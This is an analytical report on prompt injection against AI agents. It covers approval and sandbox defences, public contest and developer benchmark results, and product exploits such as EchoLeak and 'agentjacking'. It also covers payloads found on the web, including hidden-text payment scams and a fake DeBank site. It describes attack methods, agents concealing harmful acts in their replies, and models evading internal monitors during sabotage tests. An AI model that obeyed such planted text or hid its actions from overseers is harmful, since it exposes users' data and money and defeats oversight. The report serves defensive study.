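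An attacker can still misuse whatever permissions remain. The fake "Read more" button, for instance, needs only an agent that can click while its user is logged in to a shop, and requires no private data. Splitting the permissions between two agents may not help if the agent that reads strangers' mail can pass text to the one that has the private data.

### Asking a person to confirm

OpenAI's Safe Url system is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer.

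How much protection human approval gives depends on what the person sees. Claude in Chrome asked users to approve the click in Choi and colleagues' attack, but didn't say which button it would press. The coding agents did show the command, along with an explanation based on the false data, so a user would have read that the maintainer had recommended it. The model that checked the agent's actions referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person, but gave the right reason for only one. An approval request that shows the actual recipient and contents, as Safe Url's does, is harder to falsify than one that repeats the agent's account.

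Every request for approval also takes the user's time. A developer can catch a false review by rereading the code, but then has little use for an agent that reviews code. The Frontier Model Forum warns that inattentive approval can create an "illusion of oversight", and that checking each output is impractical when many agents work in parallel.

### Isolation

A sandbox limits which files and websites an agent can reach. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that credentials which never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker.

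A sandbox does not always contain a hijacked agent. If the agent is allowed to contact a website, it may be able to send stolen data there, and it can damage any files the sandbox lets it change. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of Anthropic's own account from May 2026, lists data leaving through approved domains among the incidents Anthropic encountered. Anthropic has claimed that sandboxing Claude Code leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", which is too strong as a general claim.

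Tighter isolation would prevent more attacks, but it would also keep the agent from much of the work that companies want it to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. Anthropic thinks better models and safeguards have made failures less likely (a lower p in the profit formula), while the damage a failure could do keeps growing (a higher v).

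### Whether developers expect a solution

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concludes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison because users can learn to spot scams, but only the developer can fix the model. It argues that the comparison therefore shifts responsibility or makes failure seem acceptable. OpenAI's post of March 2026 partly answers this objection by making the system's designers responsible for limiting the damage. In the same post, OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a person, though using one won't always be practical or worth the cost.

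When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that even a 1 percent success rate was a meaningful risk. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries at that rate would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99^100 = about 0.63

Newer models have improved enough to make some observers more hopeful. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a small sample. If each scenario were a single independent trial, a model that failed 2 percent of the time would still have about a 7 percent chance of a perfect score. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0 percent of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark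 of 1,810 attacks, 8.5 percent succeeded against the company's newer model.

Google's researchers helped design CaMeL, and the company has acknowledged the false-data flaws, but neither is a prediction about whether anyone will solve the problem. The Frontier Model Forum says only that research on prompt injection is still maturing and that agents' security shouldn't rely on detection alone.

OpenAI and the NCSC doubt that prompt injection will be completely solved, while Anthropic hopes for agents that can do high-value work "without significant prompt injection risk". All three could be right, because a risk can become small enough to accept without disappearing.

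### From lasting weakness to successful attacks

The history of SQL injection shows that a flaw can cause many breaches even when a complete fix exists. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, and developers could prevent it, but according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build language models into most of their software.

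Even without a complete fix, the weakness could cause few losses if models rarely obeyed planted text and most agents could do little harm when they did. The technical argument implies that p stays above zero, but it does not determine the other terms in the profit formula.

This supports the forecasters who say that agents will remain worth attacking. The larger forecasts depend on that, but it isn't a reason to expect that a quarter of breaches will involve agents by 2028, or that agents will be attacked more often than people. People have no complete defense against deception either, so a lasting weakness doesn't by itself make agents easier targets than people.

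## What controlled tests show

Nobody can yet rule out prompt injection, so its success rate matters. Researchers estimate that rate by attacking agents, usually in simulated accounts where no money or data is at risk. Most of their results concern p, the chance that a model follows instructions planted in text. Demonstrations against real products also test q, the chance that permissions and controls then allow the action.

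### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a three-week public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the contest, which offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded.

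The contest had 41 scenarios. Each gave an agent an ordinary job and let the attacker write text in one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for work such as shopping, healthcare or finance. In 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

The harmful act always resembled the work the agent was already doing. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker, who wrote a marketing email that is in the same inbox, wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In another, a coding agent is supposed to fix a bug, and the attacker wants it to add a backdoor.

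Most attacks had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had performed the harmful act, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply revealed it. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the final reply, and the full record of an agent's tool calls is often too long to inspect. Seven scenarios used only the first check and two used only the second.

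Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0 and 1.3 percent. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

| Setting | All models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
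|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools | 4.8% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Operating a screen | 3.1% | 1.1% | 16.2% |

Coding had the lowest overall rate, at 2.5 percent. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this is because they built the coding scenarios from real work sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training more closely than simulated ones.

These rates leave out most cases in which the agent did the harmful act but revealed it in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the act in about 16 percent of attempts and passed both checks in about half of those. Opus 4.5 passed both checks in only 23.7 percent of the attempts in which it performed the act, so its rate without the concealment requirement would be about 2 percent instead of 0.5. Concealment is essential to an attacker who wants to stay in a company's systems for months, but less important to a thief who needs only one payment to go through.

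The participants had several advantages over a real attacker. They knew which action they had to cause, and they could read the whole conversation that preceded the attack and see which tools the agent had used. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models, and most of the models ran without their usual written reasoning. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

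In other ways the contest made hijacking harder. Each attack had to work through one piece of text in a single turn, so an attacker couldn't follow up on the agent's response. The averages also mix beginners with experts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert's success rate under the same rules could therefore be well above the published average.

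Several developers with models in the contest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, also helped design the scenarios. But participants saw the models under random names, so they could not deliberately favor one company's models.

### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker who wants to hijack thousands of agents needs text that works on more than one model. To test whether attacks that succeed on one model also work on others, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on all 13 models and two others.

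Attacks that had broken a strong model often worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the collection that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks rarely transferred from weaker models to stronger ones. Those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Sonnet 4.5 only 1 percent of the time.

Across the whole collection, 53 percent of attacks worked on Qwen3 VL, 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 percent on Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than the contest's because the collection contains only attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

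Some attacks also needed little rewriting for a new task. One participant wrote the largest group, 63 nearly identical texts that told the agent it was in a simulation and presented a fake control panel. Versions of this text succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, so one person with a good template can threaten many kinds of agent.

This partly supports the economic argument that one planted text can reach many agents. An attack that fools the most resistant model will probably work against most others, but an attack tested only on a cheap, downloadable model may fail on the models most companies use. Attacks often failed on a second try even against the model they had originally fooled.

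### Why fixed test sets understate the risk

Earlier benchmarks such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo gave researchers ready-made tasks and attacks for comparing agents. A fixed list becomes less informative with age, because developers learn which wordings fool their models and train against similar ones. Scores then improve, but a real attacker who finds that one wording no longer works will try another.

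Google DeepMind has tested Gemini with an adaptive attack called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which a program writes several candidate texts and tries them on the target. According to SecurityWeek, the program discards the texts that fail, develops the promising ones, and repeats this until one succeeds. In an email scenario, the attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0. Training greatly reduced that rate, but it was still 53.6 percent against Gemini 2.5.

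Google argues in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. Google's test is stricter than the contest in one respect, because the attacker can't see the conversation. The planted text has to extract sensitive information from whatever conversation the agent is having.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had stopped nearly all the attacks their designers tried. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time.

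Later results suggest that automated attackers can also do much better than most people. OpenAI built a copy of Gray Swan's contest and tested GPT-Red, its automated attacker, against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. An attacker better than the contest's participants could therefore exceed the contest rates without extra access.

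In another test, GPT-Red attacked a Codex agent in ten data-theft tasks it had not trained on. According to The Hacker News (2026), it made the agent send out sensitive data more often than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI used that model as the attacker. OpenAI also reported that its latest model resisted over 97 percent of the attacks in several older indirect tests. OpenAI dropped two such tests from its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

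Attackers will probably keep getting stronger, because the progress that improves agents also improves the models that attack them. OpenAI trains its automated attackers from its most advanced models and expects the attackers to become more capable as those models improve. Criminals can't use OpenAI's internal attackers, but they could train weaker ones from downloadable models.

Different kinds of tests can also produce different rankings. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found that agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is consistent with chance. A company therefore can't assume that a model with a good general safety score is also hard to hijack. The benchmarks covered several kinds of safety, including whether agents carry out harmful requests from their own users, so the result doesn't show that prompt-injection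 tests contradict one another.

### What developers report

Developers now publish their own measurements, but they use different attacks, numbers of attempts and safeguards, so the best comparison is between an older and a newer model in the same test.

In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, which use GPT-Red, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that a second GPT-6 model, Sol, resisted 97.13 percent. OpenAI also commissioned an outside test from Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks from its competitions in early 2026.

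Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised Anthropic's 319-page safety report, gives a figure for Claude Fable 5 under adaptive attacks on coding agents. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions for vetted users, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on the outside benchmark for indirect injection.

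The evidence on Gemini 4 comes from the security company PromptArmor, not from Google. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. Some of its attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, and PromptArmor knows of no other benchmark whose attacks have.

In the table, a dash means that the source gives no such detail alongside the result.

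| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Older model in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect attacks | Average for one attempt | — | 0.21% | 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | — | — | 2.87% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | — | 0.41% | 2.09% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
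| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Outside benchmark of indirect attacks | — | — | Anthropic's best result to that date | — |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor, office tasks | — | — | Some | — |

The table can't show whether Fable 5 is safer than GPT-6 Astra. The 0.41 percent figure covers only coding tasks, while Gray Swan's 8.5 percent figure also covers agents that use other tools or operate a screen.

The two results for Astra also measure different things. OpenAI averaged the outcomes of single attempts, while Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work in a given scenario. OpenAI also trained Astra with GPT-Red, the attacker used in its internal test. A model trained against one attacker may resist others less well, so Gray Swan's result is a useful check on OpenAI's.

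Gray Swan's outside test used attacks from competitions held months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. An attacker who could experiment on Astra might find better ones. The test therefore relied on a fixed set of attacks, a problem Gray Swan had hoped to avoid by repeating its competitions with new scenarios and models.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's percentages are shares of attempted attacks in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach. To estimate that probability, a company would also need to know how often attackers target its agents and what those agents are allowed to do.

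### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to three rates. The lowest is the one OpenAI measured for Astra in its internal test.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
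|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |

Dziemian and colleagues warn that even low attack success rates matter when an agent processes thousands of outside texts a day. But most of those texts are harmless, so k is only the number of attacks among them.

Real attack attempts aren't independent, and measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 show how much this matters. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan found that a strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The rate in the public contest was 0.5 percent, but that contest also counted weak attacks and required concealment.

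| Attempts | Measured | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but is far too high for 100. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose that 37 percent of them can't be broken at all, and that each attempt on the others succeeds 7.46 percent of the time. The average for one attempt is then 4.7 percent, as measured. For ten attempts it is:

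0.63 × (1 − 0.9254^10) = about 34%

For 100 attempts, the same calculation gives 63 percent. The two assumed numbers were chosen to match the results for one and 100 attempts, so only the ten-attempt result tests the idea. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios could fit as well, but the simple formula gives too high a figure for any such mixture.

Under these assumptions, after 30 failures there is an 86 percent chance that the scenario can't be broken, so the attacker would do better to move on to another company. A company whose agent has survived many attempts has some reason for confidence, as long as the attacker doesn't find a new method and the company doesn't change what the agent reads or can do.

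The simple formula can also give too low an estimate, because it doesn't account for attackers learning from failure. An adaptive attacker's tenth attempt should be better than the first. But to improve, the attacker has to find out why earlier attempts failed, and each failure leaves a strange email or web page that someone might notice.

The same model can be much easier to hijack in one setting than in another. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a screen and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

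The safeguards therefore stopped a persistent attacker in just over a quarter of the cases where the attacker would otherwise have succeeded. That reduction is useful, but a company that let this agent operate a computer with valuable access would still have needed firm limits on its actions.

### Demonstrations against real products

A simulated mailbox can lack features of a real product that would stop an attack or make one easier. Researchers therefore also attack products that companies already use, then report their findings to the makers.

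In 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An attacker with no account at the company could exploit it by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an ordinary question, the instructions could make it send out private data. The employee didn't have to open the email or click a link. Cross cites the case as proof that indirect injection can steal data with no action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

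EchoLeak closely resembled the mailbox theft that Greshake and colleagues had anticipated in 2023. It also showed that a widely used office product could have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta under its normal settings.

In June 2026 Tenet Security, which sells protection for agents, described an attack on coding agents that it named "agentjacking". The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attacker sends Sentry a false error report containing what looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. When a developer asks an agent to fix recent errors, the agent retrieves the report through MCP and runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions.

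The attacker needs only a key that lets software submit error reports. Sentry's customers publish this key in their websites' code, as Sentry intends. Tenet reported an 85 percent success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also confirmed that the attack could work against more than 100 real targets. The agents ran the attacker's code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Muncaster's article doesn't mention a fix.

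Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry keys would accept false error reports. An attacker could have hijacked agents at fewer of them, because the attack also requires a developer who has connected an agent to Sentry and asks it to deal with errors.

Tenet's 85 percent is far above the rates for coding agents in the developers' tests. The attack probably succeeds more often because the user has asked the agent to follow up on error reports, and the false report looks like a normal part of that work. Choi and colleagues' false-data attacks exploited coding agents in a similar way and beat defences that stopped nearly all ordinary injections. Low attack success rates on injection benchmarks may therefore make companies overconfident about attacks of this kind.

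In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four more demonstrations by separate research teams within about ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and agents' memory. Constantin argues that they share one cause: when people give a model access to their email and calendar and the power to act, attackers can exploit mistakes that would previously have been only embarrassing.

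The firm Manifold Security carried out the attack on Claude for Chrome. The assistant has nine built-in tasks, which it starts when the user clicks, but it didn't check that a click came from a person. Another browser extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The attacker would first have to get a malicious extension onto the victim's browser, which is much harder than sending an email.

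Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking. Constantin described the missing check in the present tense on 20 July, which suggests Anthropic had not yet added it.

In this attack, Claude was performing one of its normal tasks and had no way to know that its user hadn't requested it. Because the attack doesn't depend on deceiving the model with planted text, better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, but an ordinary software check would have. Results on prompt injection therefore cover only some of the ways to take over an agent.

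These demonstrations all show that an attack was possible under stated conditions, but not how many criminals have the skill or interest to carry one out. Researchers also choose products in which they expect to find vulnerabilities. The demonstrations are therefore more useful as warnings about particular combinations of access than as estimates of how often agents are hijacked.

### Whether newer models are harder to hijack

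Each developer's newer models are mostly harder to hijack than its older ones. In the rerun of Gray Swan's collected attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. The success rate of adaptive attacks on coding was about four fifths lower for Fable 5 than for Claude Opus 4.8. Astra resisted hijacking better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both OpenAI's test and Gray Swan's.

Astra also improved in a test that used messages from other agents. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and let it find a message board whose posts encouraged it to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52 percent of runs. Astra read and engaged with the board in 27 percent of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's rate does not estimate how often it would happen in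 normal use.

General ability doesn't seem to protect a model from hijacking. A model's developer and training mattered more. Dziemian and colleagues compared the contest results with scores on a difficult science test and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models were hijacked slightly less often, but with 13 models the pattern could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi.

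A company can't assume that buying a more capable model will make its agents safer. It also has to consider which version it runs, because many agents use smaller or older models to save money, and attacks developed against the strongest models tend to work on those too. Zscaler found that 4 of 26 models paid a fraudulent site, which shows how much the choice of model can matter.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 resisted indirect injection better than Anthropic's earlier models but accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The second result comes from tests of misuse by the model's own user. But attackers also put such claims in planted text, so a model that readily accepts its user's claims needs to be good at distinguishing the user's messages from planted text.

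### What a capable agent is worth to an attacker

Most injection tests count an attack as successful if the agent performs one forbidden act. They don't measure how much harm the agent could do afterwards, and a more capable model may help the attacker do more.

Astra is the first OpenAI model whose hacking ability the company classifies as critical. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A criminal who hijacked an agent with those abilities might need to give it only a general goal. But developers add safeguards against harmful hacking, and these may stop a hijacked agent just as they stop a malicious user.

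More capable agents may also be better at hiding what they have done. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. In both cases, the testers gave the model the instruction. A hijacker would have to plant a similar instruction in text the model reads, and these models rarely follow instructions planted that way.

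The contest gives mixed evidence on concealment. Among the Claude models, the more resistant ones were worse at hiding a harmful act once they had performed it. Haiku 4.5 passed both checks in 41.9 percent of such cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 37.1 percent and Opus 4.5 in 23.7 percent. Of Amazon's Nova models, by contrast, the newer one was harder to hijack but passed both checks more often.

The overall danger rises if the damage from a successful attack grows by a larger factor than the chance of success falls. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent for Astra, a reduction by a factor of about 3.2. If controls stayed the same and a hijacked Astra could do more than 3.2 times as much damage as a hijacked Sol, the expected loss from those attempts would be higher with Astra.

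The damage also depends on the agent's access, which these success rates don't measure and which Anthropic has widened for Claude inside the company.

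## Hostile content and criminal tools found in the wild

Controlled tests measure what happens when someone attacks an agent, but not how many people try. To find out, researchers search public web pages for planted instructions, read criminal forums and run decoy servers. Most of the attempts they find have no known victim.

### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for indirect prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Most of these are static pages from the English-speaking web, including blogs, forums and their comments.

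A simple search for typical phrases mostly turned up articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google worked in three steps. A program picked out pages with common attack phrases. Gemini then judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged in the surrounding document. Finally, people reviewed the results. Most of the genuine instructions were of six kinds:

- Pranks, such as an invisible line telling assistants to change their tone.
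- Guidance, such as a request to add context to a summary.
- Search manipulation, in which a business tells assistants to recommend it over others.
- Deterrence, from polite requests not to read the site to a link that leads agents to a page that never finishes loading.
- Data theft.
- Destruction, such as commands to delete all the files on the user's computer.

Google labels only data theft and destruction as malicious, and found little sophistication in either. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* describes a page with instructions for the AI to email out the computer's list of user accounts, its login keys and its network address. Google thought the website's author was running an experiment. It found no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025, and considered the deletion commands unlikely to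 work.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It expects attacks to keep growing in scale and sophistication, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers' use of AI makes attacks cheaper.

Google did not publish a base count, so the percentage is hard to interpret. It could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33, or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also did not say whether it had adjusted for the size of the snapshots, which can differ by a billion pages.

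### How common planted instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made an independent count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

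Very few of these were attempts at theft or sabotage. Thirteen were meant to extract confidential information, nine of them only the model's standing instructions. Another 157 contained commands to do things like delete a database. The two groups appeared on at most 151 pages. A full snapshot would therefore contain at most about 300 such pages, and a 32 percent rise would add roughly 100. This is only a rough guide to Google's base count, because the two teams searched for different phrases and may have classified them differently.

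The largest group, with 8,469 instructions, was meant to make an AI produce rubbish, such as strings of random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by getting any AI that filled in a form to include a particular phrase. Some instructions had more than one purpose. In the Common Crawl data, website operators planted 81 percent of the instructions on their own sites, often to interfere with companies that collect web pages automatically.

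Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted instructions worked. They took 100 different instructions and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, at 8 percent. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as an attack but followed it anyway.

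These models could only write summaries, so the results don't show whether an agent would have deleted a file or sent money. The low average also makes some models look safer than they were, because a page's full code was often too long for them to process and they failed before they could obey anything.

The researchers checked older copies of the same pages, and about two thirds of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained planted instructions. A scan therefore counts instructions that have accumulated over time, and the total can rise even if people are adding new ones more slowly.

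### Forcepoint's ten examples

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published in the same week as Google's report, describes examples that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites.

| Instruction to the AI | Sewani's description of the aim |
|---|---|
| Send the author a secret API key and don't reveal "the flag" | Theft of an access key |
| Refuse questions about the page on copyright grounds and write a poem about corn | Denial of service |
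| Open the site's administration page | Unauthorised navigation |
| Send users to a particular website | Traffic hijacking |
| Credit the blog's author, suggest hiring the author as a consultant, and repeat the word "cows" | Output hijacking |
| Delete a folder that may contain backups | Data destruction |
| Send $5,000 through PayPal | Financial fraud |
| Change its output, in wording that Sewani thinks several people share | Output hijacking, perhaps a test |
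| Give a generic refusal | Denial of service |
| Make a donation through a payment link | Financial fraud |

Several of these are milder than their labels suggest, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* calls some fairly innocuous. In hacking contests, a "flag" is the hidden text that players have to find, so the page asking for an API key may be part of a puzzle whose author didn't want AI to solve it. The request for a generic refusal was labeled "AI funnies". Sewani suspects the label was meant to mislead anyone who inspected the code, but the request may have been a joke.

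The $5,000 instruction looks more serious. It included a payment link and told the agent which buttons to press, and Sewani concluded that whoever wrote it meant agents to carry it out immediately. But the writer made little effort to hide. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, lists the same request on two sites with similar names, and the PayPal account has the same name as one of them. Few people would also let an agent send $5,000 without asking them first. Neither team reports that anyone paid.

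Forcepoint and Google differ on how organised this activity is. Forcepoint's Sewani argues that identical wording on several sites suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation", whereas Google mostly saw individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Shared wording is weak evidence of coordination, because website owners can copy a joke or a defence from one another. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the instructions in their data, but they saw no sign of coordination.

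A scammer clearly wrote one of the pages that Unit 42 found. It advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad-checking system to approve it. The scammer disguised them in different ways, so that some might get through if a filter caught others. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working against an ad-checking system in real use.

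### A $3 charge for coding agents

In July 2026 Zscaler described two campaigns that were more deliberate than most of Forcepoint's examples. One was the $3 licence scam, which would have to reach many agents to cover its costs.

The scammer targeted agents that search the web while fixing code, using a page disguised as documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. The scammer used search poisoning, filling the page with the library's name and terms that developers use when looking for help with errors so that search engines would rank it highly.

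The page hid instructions for agents in text positioned far off the edge of the screen and in structured data, which websites normally use to tell search engines what a page is about. Both sets of instructions presented a $3 developer licence as the solution to an error. An agent could pay by card or send 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the scammer's wallet. The page would then generate a fake licence key.

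Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten code repositories, each linked to a similar site. The repositories had names suggesting useful tools, such as a monitor for new sneaker releases. SC Media reports that other sites in the group asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. One of the ten sites, which pressed agents to buy $45 running shoes, was already on Unit 42's list in March, so the operation was at least four months old when Zscaler described it.

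Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the scammer may have chosen amounts between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. In the profit formula, the scammer would be accepting a lower v, the value taken each time, to get a higher q, the chance that the agent's controls let the payment through.

Zscaler's sandbox test couldn't check this explanation, because its agent had no spending limit. The four of 26 models that paid were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the easiest model to hijack in Gray Swan's public contest.

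There is no evidence that an agent outside the test ever paid. The scammer's wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the 0.0012 ether requested. They were larger, and Zscaler suggests that they may have come from earlier scams. Card payments would not appear in the wallet, so a victim could have paid by card. Even a matching payment could have come from a person, because the page offered the same fake key to human visitors.

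OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, states that the two campaigns Zscaler described caused financial losses. Zscaler documented no such losses. It did claim that its sandbox results demonstrated "measurable real-world impact", which overstates the results of a test with no real victims.

### A fake site that only some models believed

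The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site's web address used DeBank's name with a different ending. Hidden text told AI systems to treat the site as the official one and rank it first when users asked for DeBank's login page or wallet download. The structured data also falsely named the real DeBank as the publisher.

For this test, Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the agent which addresses it could trust for DeBank. The results depended on what else the agent could read:

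| Pages the agent received | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official one | None of 26 |
| The fake site and other web sources, but not the official one | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

A company can reduce the risk of such mistakes by giving its agent a list of official addresses, without waiting for a better model.

This campaign could also harm people who use AI assistants. If an assistant recommends the fake login page, its user may go there and enter a password. Attackers already deceive people in a similar way by poisoning the results of ordinary search engines. Zscaler did not report whether the site had deceived anyone.

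### What web scans miss and overcount

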